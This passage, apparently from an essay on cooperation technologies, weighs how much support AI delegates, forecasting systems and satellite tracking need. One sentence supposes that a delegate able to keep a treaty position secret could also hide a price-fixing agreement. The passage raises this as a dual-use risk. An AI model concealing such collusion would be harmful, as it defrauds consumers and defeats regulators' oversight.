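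Delegates and forecasting systems need less help because companies are already building them. Adapting them for use by rivals is neglected, but even that work could spread to commercial products, and a delegate that can keep a treaty position secret can also hide a price-fixing agreement. Satellite tracking needs the most restraint because governments will pay for it whether or not it makes agreements easier.
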